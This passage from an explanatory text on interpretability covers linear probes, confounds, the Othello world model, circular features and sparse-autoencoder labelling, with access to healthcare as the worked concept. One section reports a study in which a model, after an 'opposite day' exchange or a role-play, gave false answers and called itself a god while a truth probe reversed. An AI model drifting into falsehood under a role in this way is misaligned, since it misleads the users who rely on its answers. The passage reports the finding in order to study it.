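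A single counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". It also helps little with any particular concept, since a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 small is weak evidence for a direction for access in Gemma 3. The causal form makes definite predictions, but it needs a counterpart for every input. Passage A has one, in which the clinic charges $200. Passage C, about the prize-winning building, has no obvious counterpart, because it contains nothing about access to reverse.

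### Three properties that can come apart

People who call a concept "linear" may mean that a flat boundary separates its classes, that one direction serves in every context, or that concepts add up as vectors. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, define these properties separately. A small example shows why that matters. Suppose that a network has two activations, and that passages about hospitals are at (0, −1) if access is poor and at (0, 1) if it is good. The change from poor to good is (0, 2). Passages about dentists with poor access are at (5, −1), and there are three possibilities for those with good access:

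| Good access to a dentist | Change from poor to good | What is true of hospitals and dentists together |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | (3, 2) | A straight line separates good from poor access |
| (5, 3) | (0, 4) | The change also has the same direction for both |
| (5, 1) | (0, 2) | The change also has the same length, so the vectors add up |

Each row adds a property to those in the row above. The last row is the only one in which adding the hospital vector (0, 2) to the activations for a passage about an inaccessible dentist gives exactly the activations for the passage about an accessible one. A probe that classifies passages correctly establishes only the property in the first row.

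Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 networks that process images. They asked, for instance, whether going from two to three has the same direction in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. They found a consistent direction within each kind of image in every case, but it carried over detectably between kinds in only 46.9% of comparisons. For going from dry to wet, the corresponding figures were 97.8% and 18.3%. They call this pattern *fragmented linearity*. In networks with stronger directions within each kind of image, the directions also tended to carry over more between kinds.

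Language should make it easier for different cases to share a representation, because the word "three" can accompany both fingers and digits. But passages B and D (the insurance that no surgeon accepts) have hardly any vocabulary in common. A judge model could have one direction for distance and another for refusals, related only in that a linear probe separates both from good access. The model would then lack the common component that Davies's test for a tacit rule requires.

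### Training a probe

To look for a direction, a researcher collects passages with known labels, runs the model on each, and records the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, such as the last token of the passage. The simplest way to get a direction from these vectors is to subtract averages:

d = (average h for good access) − (average h for poor access)

score(h) = (h − m) · d / |d|

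where m is the average of all the training vectors and |d| is the length of d. A positive score means that the passage is on the "good" side. This method needs no optimization, but it ignores how much the activations vary within each class.

Logistic regression takes that variation into account. It models the probability of good access as

P(good) = σ(w · h + b)

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the following total as small as possible:

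loss = −Σ [y · ln P(good) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − P(good))]

where y is 1 for passages with good access and 0 for the others. If w · h + b is 2, the probability is 0.88. That adds 0.13 to the loss if the passage does describe good access and 2.13 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive. For labels on a scale, such as ratings from 1 to 5, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

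High accuracy on the training passages is very weak evidence that a probe has learned a pattern that generalizes. In Gemma 3, a probe has 5,376 weights and a constant, which is normally enough to fit any labels on up to 5,377 passages. The probe therefore has to be tested on passages outside its training set.

### How a probe can learn the wrong concept

Even a probe's accuracy on new passages can mislead if they come from the same badly chosen collection as the passages used to build it. Suppose that a network has one axis for the topic of healthcare, from 0 to 4, and another for the level of access, from −1 to 1. A researcher uses passages about good clinics, which average (3, 1), as examples of good access, and passages about football, which average (0, 0), as the contrast. The difference of means is (3, 1), which is only 18 degrees from the topic axis. The probe scores each passage by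 taking the dot product of its activations with (3, 1). The midpoint between the two averages, (1.5, 0.5), scores 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, so the probe classifies any passage that scores above 5 as showing good access.

A better collection contains only passages about healthcare. Half describe good access and average (3, 1), and half describe poor access and average (3, −1). The difference is (0, 2), and the midpoint between the averages scores 0 along this direction. The table shows how the four passages score along both directions, along with a cheerful version of B: "The nearest doctor is three minutes away and the bus runs all night."

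| Passage | Topic, access | First probe (threshold 5) | Second probe (threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free clinic | (3, 1) | 10, good | 2, good |
| B: distant doctor | (1, −1) | 2, not good | −2, poor |
| C: award for a building | (4, 0) | 12, good | 0, undecided |
| D: insurance without a surgeon | (3, −1) | 8, good | −2, poor |
| Cheerful version of B | (1, 1) | 4, not good | 2, good |

The first probe detects topic. It passes C with the highest score of all and fails B because B has few healthcare words. Although failing B looks like the right answer, the probe fails the cheerful version too. It would still classify new passages about clinics and football almost perfectly.

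Real datasets have the same problem. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, trained probes on a small model to distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions. In the initial data, prompt length alone distinguished them with about 96.5% accuracy. In a new set of 400 prompts with similar lengths in both groups, length was only 65% accurate, while a single direction in the activations was 99.75% accurate. But a classifier using only word frequencies still reached 96%, so the direction provides little evidence that the model represents reasoning as such.

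Nabi also trained a probe on random labels, which got 49% right. This is a simple form of a *control task*, an idea that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own ability to learn. It guards against overfitting but not against a topic detector, because topic is a real pattern in the activations. Other tests are necessary for that:

| Test | Example for access to healthcare | What it would expose |
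|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | "Charges nothing" becomes "charges $900" in passage A | A probe for topic, length or style |
| Negation | D ends "and no surgeon in the state refuses it" | A probe for words such as "no" |
| Unseen wording | "Patients can leave their wallets at home" | A probe for "free", "charge" and similar words |
| Unseen domain | Train on hospitals, test on dentists or mental health | A direction that works only locally |

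Sentiment is a particularly likely confound, because descriptions of good access to care are usually positive. A sentiment direction like the one in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* would probably rank A above B and carry over to passages about dentists. To rule it out, the test set needs negative passages about good access ("The clinic is free and always open, but my father died there") and positive passages about poor access.

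### A direction for political perspective

Access to healthcare is an abstract social concept, so the most relevant evidence comes from studies of other abstract social concepts. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a direction from liberal to conservative in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. Political scientists calculate these scores from lawmakers' votes, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers had scores for 552 people, who were the members of the US Congress of 2019–2021 and the president.

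For each person, a prompt asked for a statement by that politician and supplied the opening words of the answer. The prompts differed only in the name. Kim and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head, 32 in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, and trained a separate ridge regression on each, for a total of 1,024 probes in that model. They trained on half of the lawmakers, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also trained small neural networks as non-linear probes. Finally, they prompted the models to write as 400 news outlets and used the average of the 32 best lawmaker probes, without retraining, to predict the outlets' political slant as rated by politically balanced panels. All figures are rank correlations:

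| Model | Best linear probe, lawmakers | Best non-linear probe, lawmakers | Linear probes, news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes did hardly any better than the linear ones, so a direction captures about as much as a more flexible function does. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15. They also considered whether the models had memorized the scores along with the names. The results for news outlets are the best evidence against this, because outlets have no voting records.

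However, a high rank correlation does not establish a graded scale. If two parties of equal size do not overlap on the scale, a prediction based only on party has a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the true scores. The best single probes reached about the same level, and averaging the 32 best raised it only to between 0.864 and 0.885. The results for lawmakers could therefore come from a direction that distinguishes left from right but contains little about how far left or right someone is. Correlations within each party would help to show whether the direction also captures degree. The same question would arise for access if the training passages described only excellent and terrible services.

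Kim and colleagues also applied the probes word by word to essays that the models wrote on immigration and abortion. Within a single essay, the probes scored text presenting arguments for abortion rights as liberal and text presenting the opposing arguments as conservative. This suggests that the direction reflects the content of a passage as well as the identity a model has adopted, although the researchers checked this only on examples. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also shifted the essays' slant. The researchers caution that the method may work less well in countries with less polarized politics.

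Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confound several concepts, so they probe for several dimensions instead. Access has the same problem. If cheap services in the training passages are usually also close and open late, a probe for overall access might measure only affordability, and testing it on passage D would reveal this.

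### Othello and the choice of concept

A probe can also fail because the researcher looked for a slightly different concept from the one the network represents. The best-known case is a small network trained on the board game Othello. It has eight layers and 512 numbers in its residual stream. Its only task was to predict legal next moves, and its training data consisted of lists of moves, such as "A4", with no rules or description of the board.

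*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like good evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg asked whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white.

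| What the probe had to identify for each square | Type of probe | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer result |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 90.9% to 99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest color for a square at that stage of the game gives 61.8%. The two descriptions of the board contain the same information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But the translation is not linear. Let x be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A piece is black if x and t are equal. A linear probe for black would need numbers p, q and r for which p·x + q·t + r is positive in the two black cases and negative in the two white ones:

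- Black: p + q + r > 0 and −p − q + r > 0. Adding these gives r > 0.
- White: p − q + r < 0 and −p + q + r < 0. Adding these gives r < 0.

No number r satisfies both conditions, so a linear probe for color can fail even when the network has perfect directions for ownership and turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found much the same accuracies and points out that "mine" is the more natural concept for this network because the rules for a legal move depend only on which pieces belong to the player and which to the opponent.

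Penchansky and Thomas's definition of access as a fit between patient and service suggests a similar problem. Whether "accepts only private insurance" is good or bad depends on whether the patient has private insurance. A probe for whether a clinic takes private insurance might fail in a model that has a reliable direction for whether *this patient* can use the clinic, or the reverse might happen. A failed probe shows that one description of the concept is not represented linearly at one place in the network, but a related description may still be.

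### Circles, spirals and rare facts

The strong form of the hypothesis is false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months in another. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day k is at roughly

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

No single direction can reproduce this order, because it would put two consecutive days at opposite ends of a line. Engels and colleagues also showed that two models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation for the starting day to a different point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the activations of the whole layer.

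These circles are still linear in the sense that each lies in a plane. The days of the week are at the corners of a seven-sided figure, and a straight line can separate any corner from the others. A linear probe for "is it Monday?" would therefore succeed, but someone who trained only that probe would not notice the circle.

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix. On an ordinary helix, a point moves steadily in one direction while circling, so the shape can represent both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. The models add two numbers by manipulating the numbers' helices, much as the small network that learned clock arithmetic combined its waves.

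In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days on the weekday circle represent anything. They moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's behavior barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model were jumping between seven separate states. The points between days didn't represent the time of day either. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the model's predictions of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction shifted them by one to two hours.

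Uncertainty between days had a different effect. When a prompt put a flight equally often on each of two days, the activation usually stayed near one of them but moved 21% to 27% closer to the center of the circle. The model thus had a second dimension for how definite the day was. A single direction for access could not separate the level of access from how definite it is, so a clinic with middling access and passage C, which leaves access open, could both have a reading of 0.

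Some relations have no linear form that researchers could find. An earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues tried to predict a model's answer to questions such as "What is the largest city in this country?" with one linear formula per relation:

answer vector ≈ W · subject vector + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every country. This worked for more than 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training data. For 25 relations, they counted how often the two terms occurred together and measured how reliably the formula could be used to change one answer into another. The correlation was 0.82. Relations were consistently close to linear once their pairs had occurred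 together about 1,000 times on average in the model OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference how early in training a model reached that number.

The correlation doesn't establish that frequency causes the linear form, and looking up a constellation is a different task from evaluating a passage. But if the result also applies to evaluation, a model is more likely to have a clean direction for affordability, which many texts discuss, than for Penchansky and Thomas's "accommodation", which covers opening hours and appointments.

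### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A direction found in one collection of texts can become unreliable in another because the surrounding text can shift the activations. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web page excerpts that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together and left their arrangement largely intact. Subtracting the average for each context reduced the scatter among activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. If a context similarly added 3 to every reading for access, the readings for good and poor services would move from 1 and −1 to 4 and 2. The direction would still rank them correctly, but we would classify both as good using a threshold of 0. This is another reason to compare passages that differ in only one fact.

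Readings can also reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a logistic probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They measured its success with a margin:

margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(incorrect answer)]

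The margin was clearly positive with no earlier conversation, but it turned negative after a short exchange in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the new direction had to identify the truth in both ordinary and opposite-day contexts. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new direction still worked for general science questions, but the margin became negative again for questions on the topic of the conversation.

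The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The direction may therefore have kept the same meaning, something like "correct from the standpoint of the current role", while the role changed. In support of this interpretation, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing in an argument between two chatbots, but changed much less when the model had written a science fiction story at a user's request. Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-play explanation over a change in belief, but they did not identify the mechanism. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and small in the 4-billion one.

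Judge models usually get a single prompt rather than a long conversation, so complete reversals may be rare. But judge prompts often assign a role, such as a strict examiner or a patients' advocate, and some include sample ratings. A probe trained to detect access under one such prompt needs to be retested under another.

Further training can also rotate a direction. Nabi compared the small model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on math problems. New probes distinguished reasoning from factual questions as well as before, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged about 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. The old direction might still work on the new model, because many different directions can separate two groups that are far apart, but it isn't safe to assume that a probe will still work after an update.

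### A family of claims

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". A steering vector, which is added to activations, and a probe vector, which is used to read them, are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose both are (1, 1). At some points inside an attention head, one can double the first coordinate and halve the weights that read from it without changing the network's output. To work as before, the steering vector must then become (2, 1) and the probe vector (0.5, 1), which lowers the cosine between them from 1 to 0.8. A close match between the two vectors can therefore depend partly on the choice of coordinates.

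The layer also matters. Lee and colleagues observe that the theoretical arguments for linear directions apply to the final layer, just before the unembedding matrix, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Most of Kim and colleagues' best probes, for example, were in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this difference, and theoretical results about the final layer don't justify using a probe at an earlier one, such as layer 15.

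Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim about linearity should name a model, a location in it, a concept with a way of measuring errors, and a collection of inputs. The concept is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

average error of (W · h + b) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. For access to healthcare, such a claim could be: "At the last token of the passage, after layer 30 of Gemma 3, a linear probe predicts health researchers' ratings of access in short news items to within half a point on average." This could turn out to be false, and a failure would leave open whether layer 40, or a probe for affordability alone, would do better.

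The formula covers only whether the network forms the representation. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that the network uses it as separate, and the Othello network shows why. Altering its "mine" and "yours" directions changed which moves it predicted, so it does use them. But in the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network also has shortcuts that don't need the full position.

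## Whether one sparse feature can stand for access to healthcare

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has thought of and collected examples for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that Bereska and colleagues used to measure superposition, doesn't require researchers to choose concepts or collect examples of them in advance. It learns to express a model's activation vectors as sums of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. If one feature tracked access to healthcare, a single number could represent the concept even if it were spread over thousands of activations.

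### Encoder, decoder and loss

The method assumes that the model stores its features in superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector x,

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a much longer list z, which holds one strength per feature, and the ReLU sets negative strengths to 0. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, adds up the results and gets x̂, a reconstruction of x. For the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Training makes the following total as small as possible on average:

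loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ z(j)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose that a model has only two activations, that passage A (the free clinic) gives (3.1, 3.9), and that the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for clinics, (0, 1) for things that cost nothing and (0.6, 0.8) for free clinics. With both b's at 0 and λ at 0.1, these are two ways to encode the passage:

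| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free clinic (5) | (3, 4) | 0.02 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Clinic (3.1), no cost (3.9) | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.1 × 7 = 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training favors the single combined feature, although its reconstruction is slightly wrong. If λ is below 0.01, training favors the two separate features instead. Whether a dictionary describes passage A with one feature or two therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature must exceed.

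A sparse feature's strength is never negative, so one feature can't represent good access with positive values and poor access with negative ones, as a direction can. A dictionary would need either separate features for good and poor access, or one feature whose strength rises from zero for no access to a high value for excellent access.

### How features get their labels

Training doesn't name SAE features, so researchers now label them with an automatic method that OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced for neurons. A language model is given texts that activate the feature, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short description. EleutherAI, a research group, instead marks the words that activate the feature most. A second language model then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues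 tested each label on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't, and scored it by the share of correct predictions.

Some features relate more to the next word than to the current one. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that one method labeled "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the strongest activation was "8", and a method that used the following tokens gave the better label "say 8". Lin runs Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features. Most of the healthcare labels there come from *oai_token-act-pair*, Neuronpedia's version of OpenAI's method. A newer Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labeling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most.

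Automatic labels tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check that turned labels into search patterns, about half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a feature with a label about web development responded to material on one programming language, Dart, and texts written to fit the label didn't activate it at all.

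A feature for healthcare in general could get a high score with the label "access to healthcare". Random texts are rarely about healthcare, so the label would still separate most of the feature's activating texts from texts about football or tax law. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out more generally that broad explanations can score well even when they are inaccurate.

Labels also depend on the model that writes them. For one Gemma 2B feature that was active in the journal title "Science of the Total Environment", GPT-4o mini wrote a label about economic agreements, while GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations". *DECODE* (2026) observes that there is no correct label to check such contradictions against.

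### The healthcare features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma 2 27B (layer 22, number 11011) that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled "access to healthcare services". Claude 3.7 Sonnet described it more broadly, as identifying text about "healthcare services, patient care, and medical support systems". Only Gemini's input included the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The first of these is "services", so that word in Gemini's label may come from the list. The feature is active on 0.067% of tokens, or about one in 1,500.

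Several other features have similar labels:

| Feature | Model and layer | Label, shortened | Among the tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11011 | Gemma 2 27B, 22 | Access to healthcare services | services, providers, treatment |
| Feature 7410 | Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | Access to health care and mental health services | care, treatment, services, screenings |
| Feature 5025 | Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | Healthcare access and treatment | treatment, services, benefits, attention |
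| Feature 28983 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 25 | Healthcare quality and access | care, cares, caring, quality |
| Feature 462 | Gemma 2 9B, 39 | Systemic barriers to healthcare access | poor, lack, inadequate, insufficient |
| Feature 2910 | Gemma 2 9B, 21 | Healthcare access and social determinants of health | inflation, proximity, coupled |

For the first four, none of the promoted words indicates whether care is easy or hard to get. "Services" and "providers" often follow "healthcare", while "care", "treatment" and "screenings" often follow "access to". Both Llama 3.1 features also make "patients" less likely, which fits a feature that completes such phrases, because people seek access to treatment, not to patients. The evidence is therefore at least as consistent with a feature that represents a topic or a set phrase as with one that represents the level of access. But this evidence is limited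 because promoted words reflect only a feature's direct effect on the output, and a feature at layer 22 can also act through later layers.

Feature 462 seems to represent lack in general. It is active on 1.462% of tokens in a broad collection of text, which is far too often for a feature specific to barriers to healthcare. The words that feature 2910 promotes have no clear link to healthcare, but its effect on them is weak, so they provide little evidence for or against it being a healthcare feature.

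The label is even less reliable for another feature of Gemma 2 9B, number 7161. GPT-4o mini described it as references to healthcare facilities, Claude 3.5 Haiku as geographic names, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as proper nouns. The feature promotes "Amtrak", "Delaware" and "Downtown" and suppresses "colour" and the pound sign, so it may be more related to the United States than to healthcare facilities.

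Two features on Neuronpedia come closer to representing access to healthcare as a social issue. One, in GPT-2, promotes "uninsured", "eligible", "poorer", "accessing" and "Medicaid". The other has two labels, one about medical treatment and one about the accessibility of health care, and promotes "afforded", "regardless" and "entitle". These words concern who can get something, but they fit both good and bad news about access.

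### Telling the readings apart

A feature's strongest examples are poor evidence for choosing between these readings, because nearly every text about access to healthcare is also about healthcare. Passages A to D are more useful. B describes the distant doctor, C the award for a building, and D the insurance that no surgeon accepts. Two more passages help:

- Passage F: "The bill on access to healthcare services is ninety pages long."
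- Passage G: "The bakery has no bread and the nearest shop is closed."

The table lists the values each reading predicts, which nobody has measured. "On" means that at least one token in the passage should clearly activate the feature.

| What the feature stands for | A | B | C | D | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access to healthcare | on | off | off | off | off | off |
| Poor access to healthcare | off | on | off | on | off | off |
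| Access as an issue, good or bad | on | on | off | on | on | off |
| Healthcare as a topic | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| The phrase "access to healthcare" | off | off | off | off | on | off |
| Lack of anything | off | on | off | on | off | on |

Passages A to D can't show whether feature 462 responds to poor access to healthcare or to lack in general, but passage G can. A real test would need many passages of each kind with different wording. Otherwise, a feature that responds to "three hours" could be mistaken for one that responds to poor access.

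### Partly random dictionaries

Even a feature that passed this test might not be a unit that the model uses. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, and many dictionaries might do that well. To test whether good reconstruction leads to the right features, Korznikov and colleagues created data from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and produced each vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

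When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features; BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200.

Features in real text vary greatly in frequency, so the researchers also tried a version in which the most common feature occurred in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this distribution, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all occurrences, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance without recovering the rest. A feature as rare as 11011 would be near the middle of the frequency range, far outside the group that the other three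 designs recovered.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. One version had random feature directions that training couldn't change. Another let the directions move, but only while their cosine with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A third had a random encoder, which largely fixed in advance which inputs would activate each feature. These are the results for BatchTopK in Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features:

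| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test transfers feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. Interpretability, measured by the score of the automatic labels, was 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the trained version.

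The summary figures are very close: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But they compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched it on all three. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

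The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.681, so this freedom to move toward real features can't explain much of the result. In the first two baselines, however, the encoder still learned which texts should activate each feature, and labels describe those texts. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

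Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The results imply that feature 11011 could have a clear label and a high score even if its direction were mostly random. They also cite work in which autoencoders found features in untrained transformers.

### Splitting, instability and curved surfaces

The features in a dictionary also change with its size. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as separate features for free clinics, distant doctors and rejected insurance. In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. In the numerical example above, the "free clinic" feature encodes passage A, so the "clinic" feature stays at 0 even though the passage mentions a clinic. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature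 Sensitivity* (2025) lists both among the problems of larger dictionaries, although they also give better reconstructions and more interpretable features.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If one run produced a feature for access to healthcare and another didn't, it would be hard to argue that the model itself contained that feature.

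Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, reply that we should expect such results if many concepts are curved surfaces and not single directions. An autoencoder can reconstruct a curved surface well in two ways. A small, fixed group of features can span the flat space that contains the surface, or different features can each cover one patch of it.

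For access, tiling could work as follows. Let the level of access run from 0 to 4, and let five features peak at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with the strength

strength = max(0, 1 − |level − peak|)

At a level of 2.3, the feature that peaks at 2 has a strength of 0.7, the one that peaks at 3 has a strength of 0.3, and the others are at 0. Multiplying each peak by its strength and adding the results recovers the level: 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.3. No single feature identifies this level, because the one that peaks at 3, for example, also has a strength of 0.3 at 3.7. Even if the model stayed the same, another training run could place the peaks at 0.5, 1.5 and so on, and a larger dictionary could use more features that each cover a narrower range.

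Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B with five autoencoder designs. Most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit of a year, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Overall, the autoencoders fell between the two ideal solutions. They spread each surface over many overlapping and partly redundant features, which the researchers call *dilution*. The researchers then grouped features by how often they were active together or excluded one another, and recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without specifying those concepts in advance. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions didn't work. The researchers warn that their method is unreliable too, because some features belong to several groups.

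They didn't test access to healthcare, and not every concept that looks like a curve behaves like one. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B treats the days of the week as seven separate states, at least in an early layer. But Bhalla and colleagues found that at layer 19, the model's output changed smoothly between neighboring days.

Korznikov and colleagues considered whether features work in groups. They object that researchers label and alter features one at a time, which makes little sense if only groups have a meaning. They also repeated the probing test with the best five features instead of one, and the trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only 3.0% to 7.9%. In five of the six settings, though, the gap was larger than with one feature, which gives some support to the idea that features work in groups. Five features may also be too few, since Bhalla and colleagues needed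 considerably more features to reconstruct a surface than the surface has dimensions.

### Filtering out chance associations

With tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by luck. If 32,000 features had nothing to do with access, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about 1,600 of them. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this problem with *knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A regression predicts the labels from features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

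W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The selection procedure is meant to keep false discoveries to no more than 10% of the selected features on average. Enkhbayar applied it to movie-review sentiment in Pythia-70M and kept 129 of 512 features. For 129 features to pass, at most 11 could have scores at or below −t.

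Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature for French text would not help judge English reviews, so the method would rightly leave it out, but it could still be a real feature. The 512 candidates were also the most active of 32,768, and selecting them this way would probably exclude any feature as rare as 11011. The guarantee also relies on an approximation of how feature strengths are distributed.

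With passages labeled for access to healthcare, this method could remove features that match the labels by luck. It couldn't remove a feature that tracks a confound such as cheerful wording, because that feature would really be associated with the labels. It also doesn't resolve the objection from random baselines, because a partly random dictionary can contain features that are truly associated with sentiment, and those could pass too.

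### What "distributed" means for a group of features

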